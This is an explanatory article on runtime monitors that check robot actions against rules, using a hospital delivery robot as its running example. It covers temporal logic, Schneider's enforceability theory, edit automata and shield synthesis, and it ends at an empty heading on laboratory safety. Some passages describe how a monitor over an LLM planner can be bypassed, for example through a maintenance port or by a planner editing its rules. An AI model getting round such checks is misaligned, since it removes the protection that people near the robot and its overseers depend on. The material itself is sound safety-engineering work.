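# Plan execution monitors that enforce policies on robot actions at runtime

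## What a plan execution monitor is and where it sits

A plan execution monitor is software that checks a robot's actions against a set of rules while the robot carries out a plan. It sits between the component that decides what the robot should do and the machinery that does it. When a proposed action would break a rule, the monitor can change the action, stop it or refer it to a person. Engineers have built execution monitors for robots since the early 1970s. The monitors now have a new use because large language models can write plans on demand, and a robot may carry out such a plan without anyone having read it.

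Take a hospital robot with a simple errand. It is to go to the pharmacy, open the medicine cabinet, take a vial and deliver it to room 12. The hospital has four rules for it:

- Rule A: never enter the isolation room.
- Rule B: do not open the cabinet before a nurse scans a badge.
- Rule C: stay at or below 0.3 m/s while a person is within 1.5 m.
- Rule D: after opening the cabinet, close it before the task ends.

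A new porter would follow all four without further explanation. A program needs each word tied to something that it can compute.

### Terms

The *planner* chooses a sequence of actions, called the *plan*. Some planners are classical search programs, which try combinations of actions in a symbolic model until one reaches the goal. Others are language models that write the steps from an instruction. An *action* is a step that the robot's software can start by name, such as "drive to the pharmacy" or "open the cabinet". A lower-level controller turns the action into motor commands. The *state* is the software's description of the world at one moment, such as where the robot is, how fast it is moving, and whether the cabinet door is open. A *predicate* is a statement about the world that is true or false at a given moment, such as "a person is within 1.5 metres". The actions and states so far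 form the *trace*. A *rule* is a condition on actions or states that a program can evaluate. *Grounding* links the words of a rule to these representations. For example, Rule A has no effect until someone has marked the isolation room on the robot's map.

The word "policy" has two meanings in this literature. In robot learning, it means a trained model that turns observations into movements, as in the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) and *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms. Papers on robot governance use it for the rules that such a model has to obey. Calling the model a "learned controller" and each requirement a "rule" avoids the ambiguity.

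### The monitoring loop

Suppose the robot has reached the pharmacy and the planner proposes to open the cabinet. The monitor receives this proposal before any motor moves. It checks the sensed state, the trace and the rules, and finds no badge scan in the trace, so the action would break rule B. It then returns a *verdict*. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) defines four verdicts: allow, modify, deny and escalate. Here, denying the action keeps the cabinet shut, while escalating it calls a nurse, who can scan a badge. Modification suits rule C better, since the robot may keep driving as long as it slows down.

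*LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into runtime checks and expresses each check as E(compile(z), sₜ, aₜ) = vₜ. Here z is the machine-readable form of a rule, sₜ is the live state at time t, aₜ is the action the controller proposes, and vₜ is the verdict, which can only be pass, modify or block. The evaluator E needs all three inputs because the same action can be harmless in one state and forbidden in another.

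An action that was allowed to start can become unsafe while it runs, for example if a patient steps out of a doorway when the robot is halfway down the corridor. Qin and colleagues therefore add a second function, which reads sensor data during the action and returns continue, pause, stop, roll back or hand over. They consider a robot properly constrained only if every action passes a check before it starts and can be interrupted until it ends. When the monitor stops an action, a *fallback* takes over, which may be as simple as braking and standing still, and the planner has to find another way or give up.

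Published systems implement this loop to very different degrees. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, present SafeGate, whose monitor checks three kinds of condition. Guards are preconditions for a particular kind of action, as in rule B. Invariants must hold in every state, as in rule A. Abort conditions describe dangers that halt the robot at once. The monitor evaluates guards and abort conditions before each action, and invariants and abort conditions after it. It therefore passes a drive that begins and ends in an empty corridor, even if the robot rushed past a patient in the middle. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) acknowledges that more is missing from its released code, which contains only the rule check before each call, although its design also includes timeouts, error handling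 and recovery.

Some monitors never intervene. The one in *MANIGUARD* lets the robot continue after a violation so that the benchmark can score safety and task success independently. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), drawing on a 2022 survey by Könighofer, Bloem, Ehlers and Pek, uses the standard terms runtime verification, for detecting violations after the fact, and runtime enforcement, for blocking, editing or replaying unsafe actions. A good detection score is evidence about verification, but little evidence about whether a robot would have stopped in time.

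### Four checks that share a name

Authors use words such as "guardrail" and "monitor" for checks that differ in what they examine and when. For example, the "inference-time monitor" in *SafeInferCom* (2026) runs while a language model is still writing the plan. These checks fall into four kinds when sorted by input and timing.

| Check | What it reads | When it runs | What it can catch in the hospital |
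|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | The instruction, sometimes with the scene and the user | Once, before planning | An order to fetch a drug for an unknown recipient |
| Plan verifier | The whole plan and a symbolic model of the world | Before the first action | A route through the isolation room |
| Monitor | The proposed action, the sensed state and the trace | Before and during actions | A missing badge scan |
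| Control filter | Motor commands, positions and speeds | Many times a second | Driving too fast beside a patient |

SafeGate contains the first three, which makes the boundaries between them easy to see. At its gate, a language model lists the hazards of the command itself, then those specific to the room, then those specific to the person. Fixed priorities then determine whether the gate authorises the command, asks a question or rejects it. The gate rejects an order to throw a knife at someone, and it holds an order to bring an unspecified bottle to an unspecified person at least until the user answers a question. But the gate checks the instruction only once, so it can approve a harmless command such as "Take a vial to room 12" and the robot can still break any of the four rules on the way.

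The plan verifier catches some of those breaches. SafeGate's version steps through the plan symbolically, updating the robot's location, the position of objects, the doors and the distance to known people, and tests the conditions at each step. It could find that a plan crosses the isolation room or omits the step that closes the cabinet. The check is only as accurate as the model it uses. *SafeInferCom* labels each plan unsafe, safe but short of the goal, or valid, and states that the labels do not cover grounding errors, omissions in the model, or failures of perception and physical execution. For example, a plan in which the nurse scans her badge at step three can be valid even if she is away when the robot reaches that step. In the paper's standard benchmarks, "unsafe" mostly means that an action's preconditions do not hold, which is much narrower than danger to a person.

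Control filters work below the level of the plan. Qin and colleagues name two families of them. A control barrier function assigns each physical state a number that is positive inside a safe region, and the filter adjusts any command that would drive the number below zero. In the Simplex architecture, a thoroughly checked controller can take over from a faster but less trusted one. Either could hold the robot to 0.3 m/s beside a patient, but neither ordinarily represents badges or a cabinet left open ten minutes earlier.

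These distinctions affect how to interpret results. Qin and colleagues class RoboGuard, a well-known guardrail for robots that run on language models, as a filter on plans before execution. A low rate of unsafe plans under RoboGuard is therefore a result about plan verification, and does not measure what happens when the world changes after a plan has passed.

### Monitors of progress towards the goal

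Execution monitoring began as a way to detect when a plan had stopped working, rather than to enforce policies. Munson (1971), working at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), argued in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* that a robot whose software cannot fully model its surroundings must monitor whether its earlier plan is succeeding. SRI's robot Shakey did this with a program named PLANEX. According to Levine (2012), in *Monitoring the Execution of Temporal Plans for Robotic Systems*, planning produced a table of the expected state of the world at each stage. PLANEX compared the actual state with the table, skipped steps that were no longer needed, and called for a new plan when no remaining step could run.

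SIPE, an SRI planning system of the 1980s, tied the monitor more closely to the planner. Its monitor used the recorded purpose of each step to find problems, and could call the planner as a subroutine to repair them. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) explicitly states the assumption that new information arrives as predicates, so the monitor doesn't have to produce them from sensor readings, which is a hard problem. Later systems often make the same assumption without stating it.

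*Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs* (De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski, 1998) formalized the idea in logic. After each step, the monitor checks for outside events. If one has occurred, it simulates the rest of the program in its model to check whether the program can still finish and achieve the goal. If so, it does nothing. Otherwise it searches for the shortest sequence of corrective actions that, placed before the remaining program, makes the goal reachable again. In the paper's demonstration, a simulated robot stacks lettered blocks in a tower to spell "rome" while a second agent interferes. The agent first covers some of the blocks, but enough free ones remain for the robot to continue. When the agent then covers the last free "o", the monitor inserts one action, which moves the covering block to the table.

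In 1994, Reece and Tate pointed out in *Synthesizing Protection Monitors from Causal Structure* that a program which tests an action's preconditions only just before the action may discover days late that one of them no longer holds. They proposed deriving monitors from the plan's causal structure. Levine's Pike system similarly uses *causal links*, each of which records that one action produces a condition that a later action needs. Pike watches that condition throughout the interval between the two actions.

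Levine illustrates the benefit with a robot that has 20 seconds to stack three blocks. At 6.5 seconds, a placed block falls off. A robot that checks only the next action picks up another block, notices the problem at 11 seconds, has to put that block down, and finishes at 26 seconds. A robot that uses causal links repairs the stack at once and finishes at 18.5 seconds. These timings are calculated from assumed durations of one or two seconds per movement. In simulation, Levine measured a delay of roughly 20 to 80 milliseconds before Pike detected a violated plan.

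Researchers are still working on how to monitor a task's progress. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model to identify the current phase of a task, detect failures and recognise completion, using an initial training set of 25 hours of multicamera recordings. Such a monitor is useful for learned controllers because one cannot tell from their outputs alone whether the task is going well.

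This kind of monitor can still miss a violation of the hospital's rules. Suppose the shortest route from the pharmacy to room 12 passes through the isolation room, which the robot is not allowed to enter. A progress check would find no problem, because every condition the plan depends on holds and the vial will arrive. Conversely, if the cabinet is empty, the errand fails even though the robot has broken no rule.

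### Permission and the reference monitor

The clearest precedent for checking whether an action is allowed comes from computer security. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report to the US Air Force on computers that people with different clearances had to share, Anderson (1972) described a *reference monitor*. It checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of authorised uses, regardless of whether the attempt serves the user's purpose. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

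His own example shows how these fail. The hardware of one Honeywell computer confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system as the reference monitor did not help, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

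For a robot, "always invoked" means that no command reaches the motors without passing through the monitor. Qin and colleagues prove that no request can bypass their checks, and they found no bypass in an audit of their simulation logs. The proof assumes that the checks sit on the only channel to the robot's machinery. This is hard to ensure on a physical robot, where a maintenance port or a second program with access to the motors would break the assumption. Protection from tampering means, among other things, that the planner cannot edit the rules or cancel a refusal. For this reason, once SafeGate's monitor has stopped the robot, it rejects every later action.

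Of the model's requirements, smallness is the hardest for robots to meet. Checking the rule "speed is at most 0.3 m/s if a person is near" takes a few lines of code, but detecting whether a person is near may require cameras, calibration and a large neural network. Anderson held that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard. The same reasoning applies to perception, because an error there can make the monitor's verdict wrong. If the detector overlooks a patient in a wheelchair, the monitor allows a breach of rule C, which is a *missed violation*. If the badge reader fails to register a genuine scan, the monitor stops a harmless action, which is a *false block*. Wilkins's assumption in SIPE set this problem aside, and a small, verified rule checker also leaves it unsolved.

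A computer that refuses to open a file is left as it was, but a robot may already be moving when a monitor refuses an action. Qin and colleagues note that a robot in mid-action must account for its joint positions, contact forces and nearby people, and that it cannot undo a collision or a dropped object. If the monitor refuses an action while the gripper is holding a glass vial, the robot needs a safe way to stop.

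### Writing the rules in temporal logic

Rules A and C apply at every moment, rule B fixes an order, and rule D requires something to happen before a deadline. A list of forbidden actions cannot express all of these rules. Many researchers use *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a formal language for statements about order and time. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), which presents an early system for constraining robots that run on language models, cites LTL's expressive range and unambiguous meaning as reasons for using it. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), which introduced RoboGuard, also uses LTL for its rules, though RoboGuard's architecture would accept another language.

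LTL takes ordinary predicates, joins them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), and adds operators that range over a sequence of states:

- *Always*, G φ: the condition φ holds now and at every later moment.
- *Eventually*, F φ: φ holds now or at some later moment.
- *Until*, φ U ψ: ψ holds now or at some later moment, and φ holds at every moment before that.
- *Weak until*, φ W ψ: the same, except that ψ may never come true, in which case φ must hold throughout. In symbols, φ W ψ = (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

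The "until" operator (U) requires its second condition to come true eventually, as *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018) spells out. The English word does not always imply this. The other operators follow from U: F φ is "true U φ", and G φ is "¬F ¬φ", meaning that φ never fails. The hospital's rules then read as follows.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| A | G ¬in_isolation_room |
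| B | ¬open_cabinet W badge_scan |
| C | G (person_within_1.5_m → speed ≤ 0.3 m/s) |
| D | G (cabinet_is_open → F ¬cabinet_is_open) |

Rule A has the simplest form, which specifies a state that must never occur. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) uses the same "always" pattern for three rules on a simulated mobile base with an arm. Each rule relates driving to arm movement, so neither the navigation software nor the arm software could enforce it alone, which is one reason to place a monitor above both.

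Rule B uses weak until because a nurse may never come. In that case, the robot waits and leaves without the vial, and the door stays shut. Ordinary until would count this trace as a breach because it requires the badge scan to happen eventually, while weak until accepts it. Under the formula, a single scan also permits every later opening, which is easy to miss in the English sentence. If the hospital wants a fresh scan each time, it needs a second clause, G (close_cabinet → (¬open_cabinet W badge_scan)), which restores the ban whenever the door closes.

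Rule C holds whenever nobody is near, whatever the robot's speed. Taken literally, it also requires the robot to slow down before anyone comes near. If a patient steps out of a doorway one metre from a robot moving at 0.8 m/s, the robot breaks the rule at that instant, before any brake can act. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* describes predictive monitors for such cases, which forecast upcoming states to detect a violation before it occurs.

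Rule D needs a decision about where the trace ends. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) presents the usual reading of LTL, over infinite sequences, in which "eventually" sets no deadline and a robot could leave the cabinet open for a year without breaking the rule. An errand is finite, and if the trace ends when the task does, the formula requires the cabinet to be shut in the final state. Its predicate describes the door, not the robot's action, so the rule also covers a door that a nurse opened, which the hospital may or may not have intended. A monitor can't detect a violation of rule D before the final state, because the robot may still close an open door while the task is running. This limits how the monitor can enforce the rule.

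## What can be proved about the rules a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists developed a theory of enforcement for programs that read files and send messages. It also applies to robots because it treats a run as a sequence of actions or states. The theory shows which of the hospital rules a monitor can enforce just by refusing actions. Refusal is not enough for rule D, or for rule C once the robot has momentum.

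### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor knows the current run up to the current step. It does not know what the program will do next, or what it would have done with other inputs. From this Schneider derived three conditions that a rule must meet if the monitor is to enforce it:

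- Each run keeps or breaks the rule by itself, without comparison with other runs.
- Once a finite trace breaks the rule, no continuation can repair it.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after finitely many steps.

A rule that meets all three conditions is a *safety property*. Informally, this means the rule requires that something bad never happen. The term isn't specifically about injury. "Never play music after ten in the evening" is a safety property, but "eventually bring the collapsed patient a defibrillator" is not.

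Some reasonable rules fail the first condition. Suppose the hospital wants nobody in the corridor to be able to guess from the robot's route which drug it is carrying. Whether a route gives the drug away depends on the routes the robot would take with other drugs, so a monitor cannot determine this from one trace. Schneider's own example is a rule against information flowing from one part of a program to another.

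Rule D fails the second condition, since the robot can still close an open cabinet until the errand ends. The monitor cannot let the robot open the cabinet and wait for it to be closed, because the run may stop at any moment. To guarantee the rule, the monitor would have to forbid the robot to open the cabinet at all, which would prevent the delivery. Rule D is an *obligation*, a rule that requires something to happen. Over endless runs, obligations without a deadline are typically *liveness properties*, which means any finite trace can still be continued so that it satisfies them.

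A monitor never breaks a safety property by forbidding too much. A robot that stays on its charging dock all day, for example, obeys rules A, B and C. Later work therefore requires a monitor to be both sound and transparent. *Soundness* means that every trace the monitor lets through obeys the rule, so an unsound monitor allows missed violations. *Transparency* means that the monitor leaves alone any trace that already obeyed the rule, and a monitor without it produces false blocks.

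Unlike halting, the "deny" verdict lets the planner try something else. Schneider found that adding this option, so that a monitor can either halt the program or notify it of a refusal, does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules. He also showed that several halting monitors running together enforce all of their rules at once. The hospital can therefore give each safety rule its own small monitor, which is easier to read and test than one large monitor.

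### An automaton for rule B

Schneider specified such rules with a *security automaton*, a set of states and the allowed transitions between them. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program. Before each step, it checks whether the current state has a transition matching that step. If so, the program takes the step and the automaton moves to its next state. Otherwise, the monitor stops the program. In Schneider's simplest example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. Reading a file moves the automaton into a second state, which has no transition for sending.

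In Rule B, by contrast, the badge scan grants a permission. Its automaton starts in the state "unscanned", which has no transition for opening the cabinet. A badge scan moves it to "scanned", where every action has a transition. Suppose the planner doesn't account for the nurse and proposes to open the cabinet on arrival.

| Event | State before | What the monitor does | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
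| Robot proposes to drive to the pharmacy | Unscanned | Allows | Unscanned |
| Robot proposes to open the cabinet | Unscanned | Denies, as no transition exists | Unscanned |
| Nurse scans a badge | Unscanned | Records the scan | Scanned |
| Robot proposes to open the cabinet | Scanned | Allows | Scanned |
| Robot proposes to take the vial | Scanned | Allows | Scanned |
| Robot proposes to close the cabinet | Scanned | Allows | Scanned |
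| Robot proposes to drive to room 12 | Scanned | Allows | Scanned |

The monitor can enforce rule B by storing one bit, which records whether a scan has occurred, instead of the whole trace. Some safety properties need memory that grows without limit, but Schneider saw no reason to expect that rules for real systems would need it.

The stricter rule, which requires a fresh scan for every opening, needs only one change to the automaton. Closing the cabinet now takes it from "scanned" back to "unscanned", so the monitor would deny a second opening after the sixth line of the table. But if "close cabinet" refers only to the robot's own action, a nurse who pushes the door shut by hand leaves the automaton in "scanned", and the robot may open the cabinet again without a scan. Schneider warned of the same problem in programs. A ban on sending messages holds only if the predicate for sending covers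 every way the program can send one. For detecting that the cabinet has closed, a sensor on the door is a better source than the robot's log of its own actions.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

Rule D requires a monitor that can do more than refuse actions. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes monitors that can also suppress an action without stopping the program, or insert an action the program never requested. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extends the analysis to programs that may run forever. It proves that these monitors, called *edit automata*, can enforce every safety property that a halting monitor can, plus some rules that are not safety properties.

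The extra power comes mainly from the monitor's ability to withhold an action that might turn out to be illegal while the program continues as if the action had succeeded. The monitor keeps withholding actions until the whole sequence has become legal, then carries them all out together. Databases handle transactions similarly, making a group of changes visible only once the group is complete.

The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *infinite renewal properties*. An endless run satisfies such a rule exactly when the trace so far is legal at infinitely many moments. One of their examples, which closely resembles rule D, requires a program to eventually close whatever it opens. An edit automaton can enforce this for one resource, but not always for two. A program might open cabinet 1, open cabinet 2, close 1, reopen 1, close 2, reopen 2 and so on forever. Every door closes again,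 but after the first step both are never shut at once, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can release the actions it has withheld. This problem does not arise if every run ends, as a hospital errand should, because on finite runs edit automata can enforce any rule that a program can check and that a run with no actions satisfies.

In theory, then, the hospital can enforce rule D. The monitor would suppress "open cabinet", feign success, withhold the next actions, and perform them all once the planner proposes to close the door. This would not work on a robot, because its camera would show a closed door and a planner that reads the camera would detect the deception. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor cannot feign an action that needs an outside system to carry it out, and that actions whose effects depend on time are also a problem. For example, a monitor cannot pretend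 to send an email and wait for the reply before deciding whether to really send it. Both limits apply to most robot actions.

The remaining option is insertion. The monitor lets the robot open the cabinet, tracks whether the door is open, and inserts "close cabinet" if the planner proposes to end the task before the door is closed. The resulting trace satisfies rule D, and if the robot closes the door unprompted, the monitor changes nothing. But the robot may be in room 12 by then, and the cabinet is in the pharmacy. To close it, the robot would have to travel back by a route that also avoids the isolation room, so the monitor would need its own planner.

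It is better to intervene when the planner first proposes to leave the pharmacy. "Do not leave while the cabinet is open" is a safety property, so the monitor can enforce it by refusal. But refusal alone leaves the cabinet open. The monitor then has to insert the closing action, and the robot must be able to perform it. A one-armed robot holding a vial may first have to put the vial down, or a jammed drawer may block the cabinet door. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor cannot insert some actions, for instance because it lacks a secret key. Similarly, a robot's monitor cannot insert an action whose physical preconditions do not hold.

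The monitor must also get a chance to insert the action. If the battery dies, the run ends without another proposal to intercept. After an emergency stop, a monitor that rejects every action, as SafeGate's does, would also reject the one that closes the cabinet. Halting to enforce one rule can therefore break another, so the fallback for a stop beside the open cabinet should include calling a nurse.

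### Events that a monitor can only observe

Adding a deadline to a rule seems to let a monitor detect when it is broken, since "close the cabinet within 60 seconds" has a definite moment of failure. In *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification*, Colledanchise, Cicala and colleagues (2021) used deadlines in this way on a humanoid service robot. The robot had to go to its charging station whenever its battery fell below 30 per cent. If the rule required only that the robot eventually go there, no finite trace could violate it, so no monitor could report a violation. They therefore adopted a logic with explicit time, which can require the robot to set off within, for example, thirty seconds.

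With a deadline, a monitor can detect the breach, but it may still be unable to prevent it. Schneider had already noticed that a monitor can halt a program but cannot halt time. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built this observation into the theory by dividing events into those a monitor can prevent, which they call controllable, and those it can only observe. They compare two rules:

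- After a failure, there must be no login for three time units.
- After a request, a delivery must follow within three time units, unless the system stops.

Both are safety properties, but a monitor can enforce only the ban on logins, by counting clock ticks and refusing logins until enough ticks have passed. Under the rule about deliveries, the trace is still legal after a request and three ticks without a delivery. The fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot refuse a tick.

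Basin and colleagues proved that a monitor that stops a system can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold. The run with no events must satisfy the rule, a program must be able to decide which finite traces still have a legal continuation, and every breach must become irreparable at an event that the monitor could have prevented. The hospital's rules differ on the last condition. Rule B meets it because a breach always occurs when the robot opens the cabinet, and the monitor can refuse that action even though it can only observe the badge scan. Rule C fails it because a person can break the rule by walking up to a moving robot.

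The paper also considers a rule that after any failure, the system must undo its earlier actions in reverse order before it continues. A monitor could enforce this rule if it could prevent failures, but it can only observe them. A second failure partway through the undoing therefore breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot avoid this by refusing actions. Robots that use the "roll back" response face this problem whenever an undoing action can fail.

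Basin and colleagues showed that a program can decide whether an LTL rule is enforceable, given a finite-state description of the possible traces and a list of the controllable events. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows at most polynomially with the length of the rule, although the running time may grow exponentially. If the rule includes explicit time limits, the memory needed can grow exponentially too. Both are worst cases, and the hospital's rules are only a few symbols long.

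A monitor can also have more control over some events than others. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) replaced the two classes of event with a lattice, a partial order of levels of control. This suits a robot monitor, which can stop the robot from opening the cabinet, can insert a closing action only while the door is within reach, and can only observe the nurse.

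A monitor that can insert actions may still meet a deadline if it starts early enough. If closing the cabinet takes ten seconds, the monitor has to begin by second 50. If the robot is also 20 seconds away, it must turn back by second 30. The monitor therefore has to compute what will still be possible later, and the automata above can do this only if someone builds that computation into them beforehand.

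### Shields as a game against the environment

*Shield synthesis* builds in that reasoning automatically. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for hardware circuits, which must produce an output at every tick. Because the circuit cannot halt and its monitor cannot delay an output until the situation becomes clearer, the monitor must replace a bad output with a good one at once. A moving robot is similar, because it has some speed at every instant and withholding a command does not stop it.

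Bloem and colleagues illustrate the method with traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The lights must never be green for both roads at once. They must be red for both when an emergency vehicle approaches, and also for an interval between green for one road and green for the other. Suppose the farm road has a green light and a faulty controller outputs green for both roads. The shield can keep green for the farm road alone or turn both lights red. Either choice obeys the rules, but the shield cannot determine which output the controller should have produced, so it tracks both possibilities and narrows them down as later outputs arrive. To return control soon, the shield may deviate from the controller for at most *k* consecutive steps after a violation. If a second violation occurs during that time, the shield stops minimizing deviation and enforces only the rules.

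Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the idea to learned controllers in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). The shield either sits before the controller and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sits after the controller and replaces only its unsafe choices. Both versions use the same calculation, which treats the run as a game between the robot and its environment.

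In each round, the environment moves first (for example, a person takes a step), and the robot responds with an action. The two moves together determine the next state. The robot wins if the game never enters a state that breaks the rule. The environment may make any move the model allows, so the robot needs a response to each one. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the robot can always keep the rule.

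A program can find this region by elimination. Let F be the set of states in which the rule is unbroken, and let δ(g, e, a) be the state that follows g when the environment makes move e and the robot takes action a. Then:

W₀ = F

Wₙ₊₁ = {g in Wₙ : for every e there is an a such that δ(g, e, a) is in Wₙ}

Each pass removes the states in which some environment move leaves the robot with no action that keeps the game within the remaining states. With finitely many states, the process must stop, and the states left form the winning region. The shield permits exactly the actions that keep the game in that region.

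For example, suppose a robot is moving toward a person who stands still at the end of a corridor divided into cells. The robot moves one, two or three cells per round, and at the start of each move it can change speed by one cell per round. Within three cells of the person, its speed must be one. A robot four cells away at speed three has not yet broken the rule, but it can only slow to speed two, which takes it to two cells away at a speed that is too high. From five cells away it also fails, because it arrives three cells away at speed two. From six it succeeds, because it arrives four cells away at speed two and can then slow to one. The calculation therefore removes the states with speed three at four and five cells away. The shield already intervenes when a robot eight cells away proposes to continue at speed three, since that would take it to five cells away. If the person may also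 step one cell closer in each round, speed three at six cells away is unsafe too.

The construction has changed little since. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) still requires that the controller be able to stay safe whatever the environment does. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) adds new definitions of when a shield interferes no more than necessary, but still builds its shields from the game's most permissive winning strategy.

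Shields do not combine as easily as halting monitors. Suppose the robot must also clear a fire door within five seconds of an alarm. It has two metres of doorway left, and a patient is standing beside it. At 1 m/s it would clear the door in two seconds, but at the 0.3 m/s that rule C allows, it needs almost seven. It can obey either rule, but not both. The hospital therefore has to solve one game that covers all the rules that can conflict. The resulting shield might keep the robot out of the doorway while a patient is nearby.

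### How early the robot has to brake

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the need for foresight with a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet. Rule C puts the robot in the same situation, and the distance is easy to calculate.

Let the robot travel at v = 1.0 m/s. It must reach u = 0.3 m/s, it can brake at a = 0.5 m/s², and t = 0.2 s pass between the moment a person comes into range and the moment the brakes act. The robot then covers

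d = vt + (v² − u²) / 2a = 0.20 + (1.00 − 0.09) / 1.0 = 1.11 m

before it is slow enough. Rule C demands the lower speed at 1.5 m, so the monitor has to trigger at 1.5 + 1.11 ≈ 2.6 m from a stationary person. A monitor that waits until the predicate "a person is within 1.5 metres" becomes true allows a breach every time the robot approaches someone at full speed.

If a person in the hospital is walking toward the robot at 1 m/s, they cover another 1.6 m during the 1.6 seconds of delay and braking, which raises the trigger distance to about 4.2 m. The same calculation gives the robot's maximum speed for a given detection range. If the robot can recognise people only from two metres away, it has half a metre in which to slow down, so its speed must not exceed about 0.67 m/s even when people are stationary.

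No trigger distance helps when a patient steps out of a doorway one metre ahead. The robot can keep rule C there only if it is already driving at 0.3 m/s whenever it nears a doorway it cannot see into. In the game, "a person appears" is a move by the environment, and the winning region depends on where the model allows that move. If the model allows it only at doorways, the robot slows down at doorways. Allowing it everywhere protects against rarer events, but the robot must then never exceed 0.3 m/s, and a 30-metre corridor takes 100 seconds instead of 30.

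Robot designers use similar margins for other resources. Colledanchise and colleagues set a hard minimum of 20 per cent battery charge but had the robot turn back at 30 per cent, because they assumed it could reach the charging station from anywhere on about 10 per cent. Control barrier functions similarly act before a limit is reached, but for continuous positions and speeds.

### What every such proof assumes

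The theorems are mathematically secure, but they concern traces and models. They apply to a robot in a corridor only if four assumptions hold:

- The rules express what the hospital wants.
- The sensed state matches the real one.
- The model of the environment includes everything that the environment can do, as far as the rules depend on it.
- No command can reach the motors except through the monitor.

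Schneider explicitly stated versions of several of these assumptions for programs, including Anderson's requirements that nothing bypass the monitor or tamper with it. Keeping commands from bypassing the monitor is difficult, but operating systems have largely the same problem, and designers can work on it with the same methods of isolation and testing.

Incorrect rules are a problem for programs too, but rules about physical actions omit more. A robot that rolls into a patient at 0.3 m/s complies with rule C, so a shield built from that rule would allow the collision. The hospital would need a separate rule about contact, and the proof does not show that this rule is missing.

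The assumptions about the sensed state and the environment are the hardest to satisfy on a robot. An operating system can identify the file a program has asked to open because the request passes through its own memory, but a robot relies on fallible perception to detect who is near. The monitors in *RVPLAN* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2022) therefore distinguish observing that something is false from not observing that it is true. Rule C should permit full speed when the sensors have confirmed that nobody is there, but not when they simply have not reported anybody, since the camera may be blocked. A monitor that treats the two cases as the same will let the robot drive at full speed with a blocked camera.

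The environment model is just as fragile. Alshiekh and colleagues do not require it to be detailed, but it must be conservative, meaning that it includes everything that can happen in reality. Suppose a freshly mopped floor halves the robot's braking to 0.25 m/s². The monitor still triggers at 2.6 m, as the proof requires, and the robot reaches the 1.5 m line at about 0.74 m/s, more than twice the limit. The monitor worked correctly, but the model had excluded braking this weak. To be safe on this floor, the monitor would have had to trigger at about 3.5 m.

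A monitor can test some of these assumptions while the robot works. RVPLAN automatically turns the preconditions in a planner's model into formulas about the trace so far, and reports when one of them fails. In the RVPLAN paper's example, a rover inspects tanks of radioactive material on a grid and plans its route around cells with high radiation. The radiation may spread after planning, so the monitor reports a violation if the rover is about to enter a cell that is no longer clear. RVPLAN can check only the assumptions written into the model, so it cannot check for a wet floor if the model has no predicate for one.

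## Measurements of turning written rules into machine checks

Proofs about monitors assume that the rule is already formal. Hospitals and laboratories write their rules in English for people who can fill in missing details themselves, so someone has to translate the rules first. The proofs don't catch mistakes in this translation. Researchers have measured how often language models make such mistakes and how well people detect them.

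### From a sentence to a running check

Suppose the hospital's manual says "Robots must move slowly around patients." Turning this sentence into rule C takes seven steps:

1. Choose the type of rule. This sentence limits a speed. It does not close off a place or fix an order, so the check compares a number with a maximum.
2. Ground the nouns and verbs. A camera cannot reliably tell a patient from a visitor, so "patients" becomes "a person". "Move" could mean the speed of the wheels, the arm or both.
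3. Fix the thresholds. "Slowly" becomes 0.3 m/s and "around" becomes 1.5 m. The manual contains neither number.
4. Decide when the rule applies. It might cover only driving, or also turning on the spot and reaching with the arm.
5. Set the response. Slowing down suits this rule better than stopping.
6. Compile the result into code that runs before and during each action.
7. Have a person who knows what the hospital meant verify the rule.

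Steps 2 to 5 add information missing from the sentence. Ye and Yin (2026) conclude in *Feedback Makes Perfect* that no translator, however capable, can be reliable if it sees only the written requirement, because people leave out thresholds and conditions that they would supply if asked.

*Plug in the Safety Chip* separates the objects in a sentence from its logic. The system extracts the phrases that refer to objects, matches them to a predefined vocabulary, translates the remaining skeleton, such as "Don't pick up A before putting B in C", and puts the names back. The language model then needs to learn only the skeleton, which stays the same whether the objects are pies or medicine vials.

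### A worked example from laboratory safety

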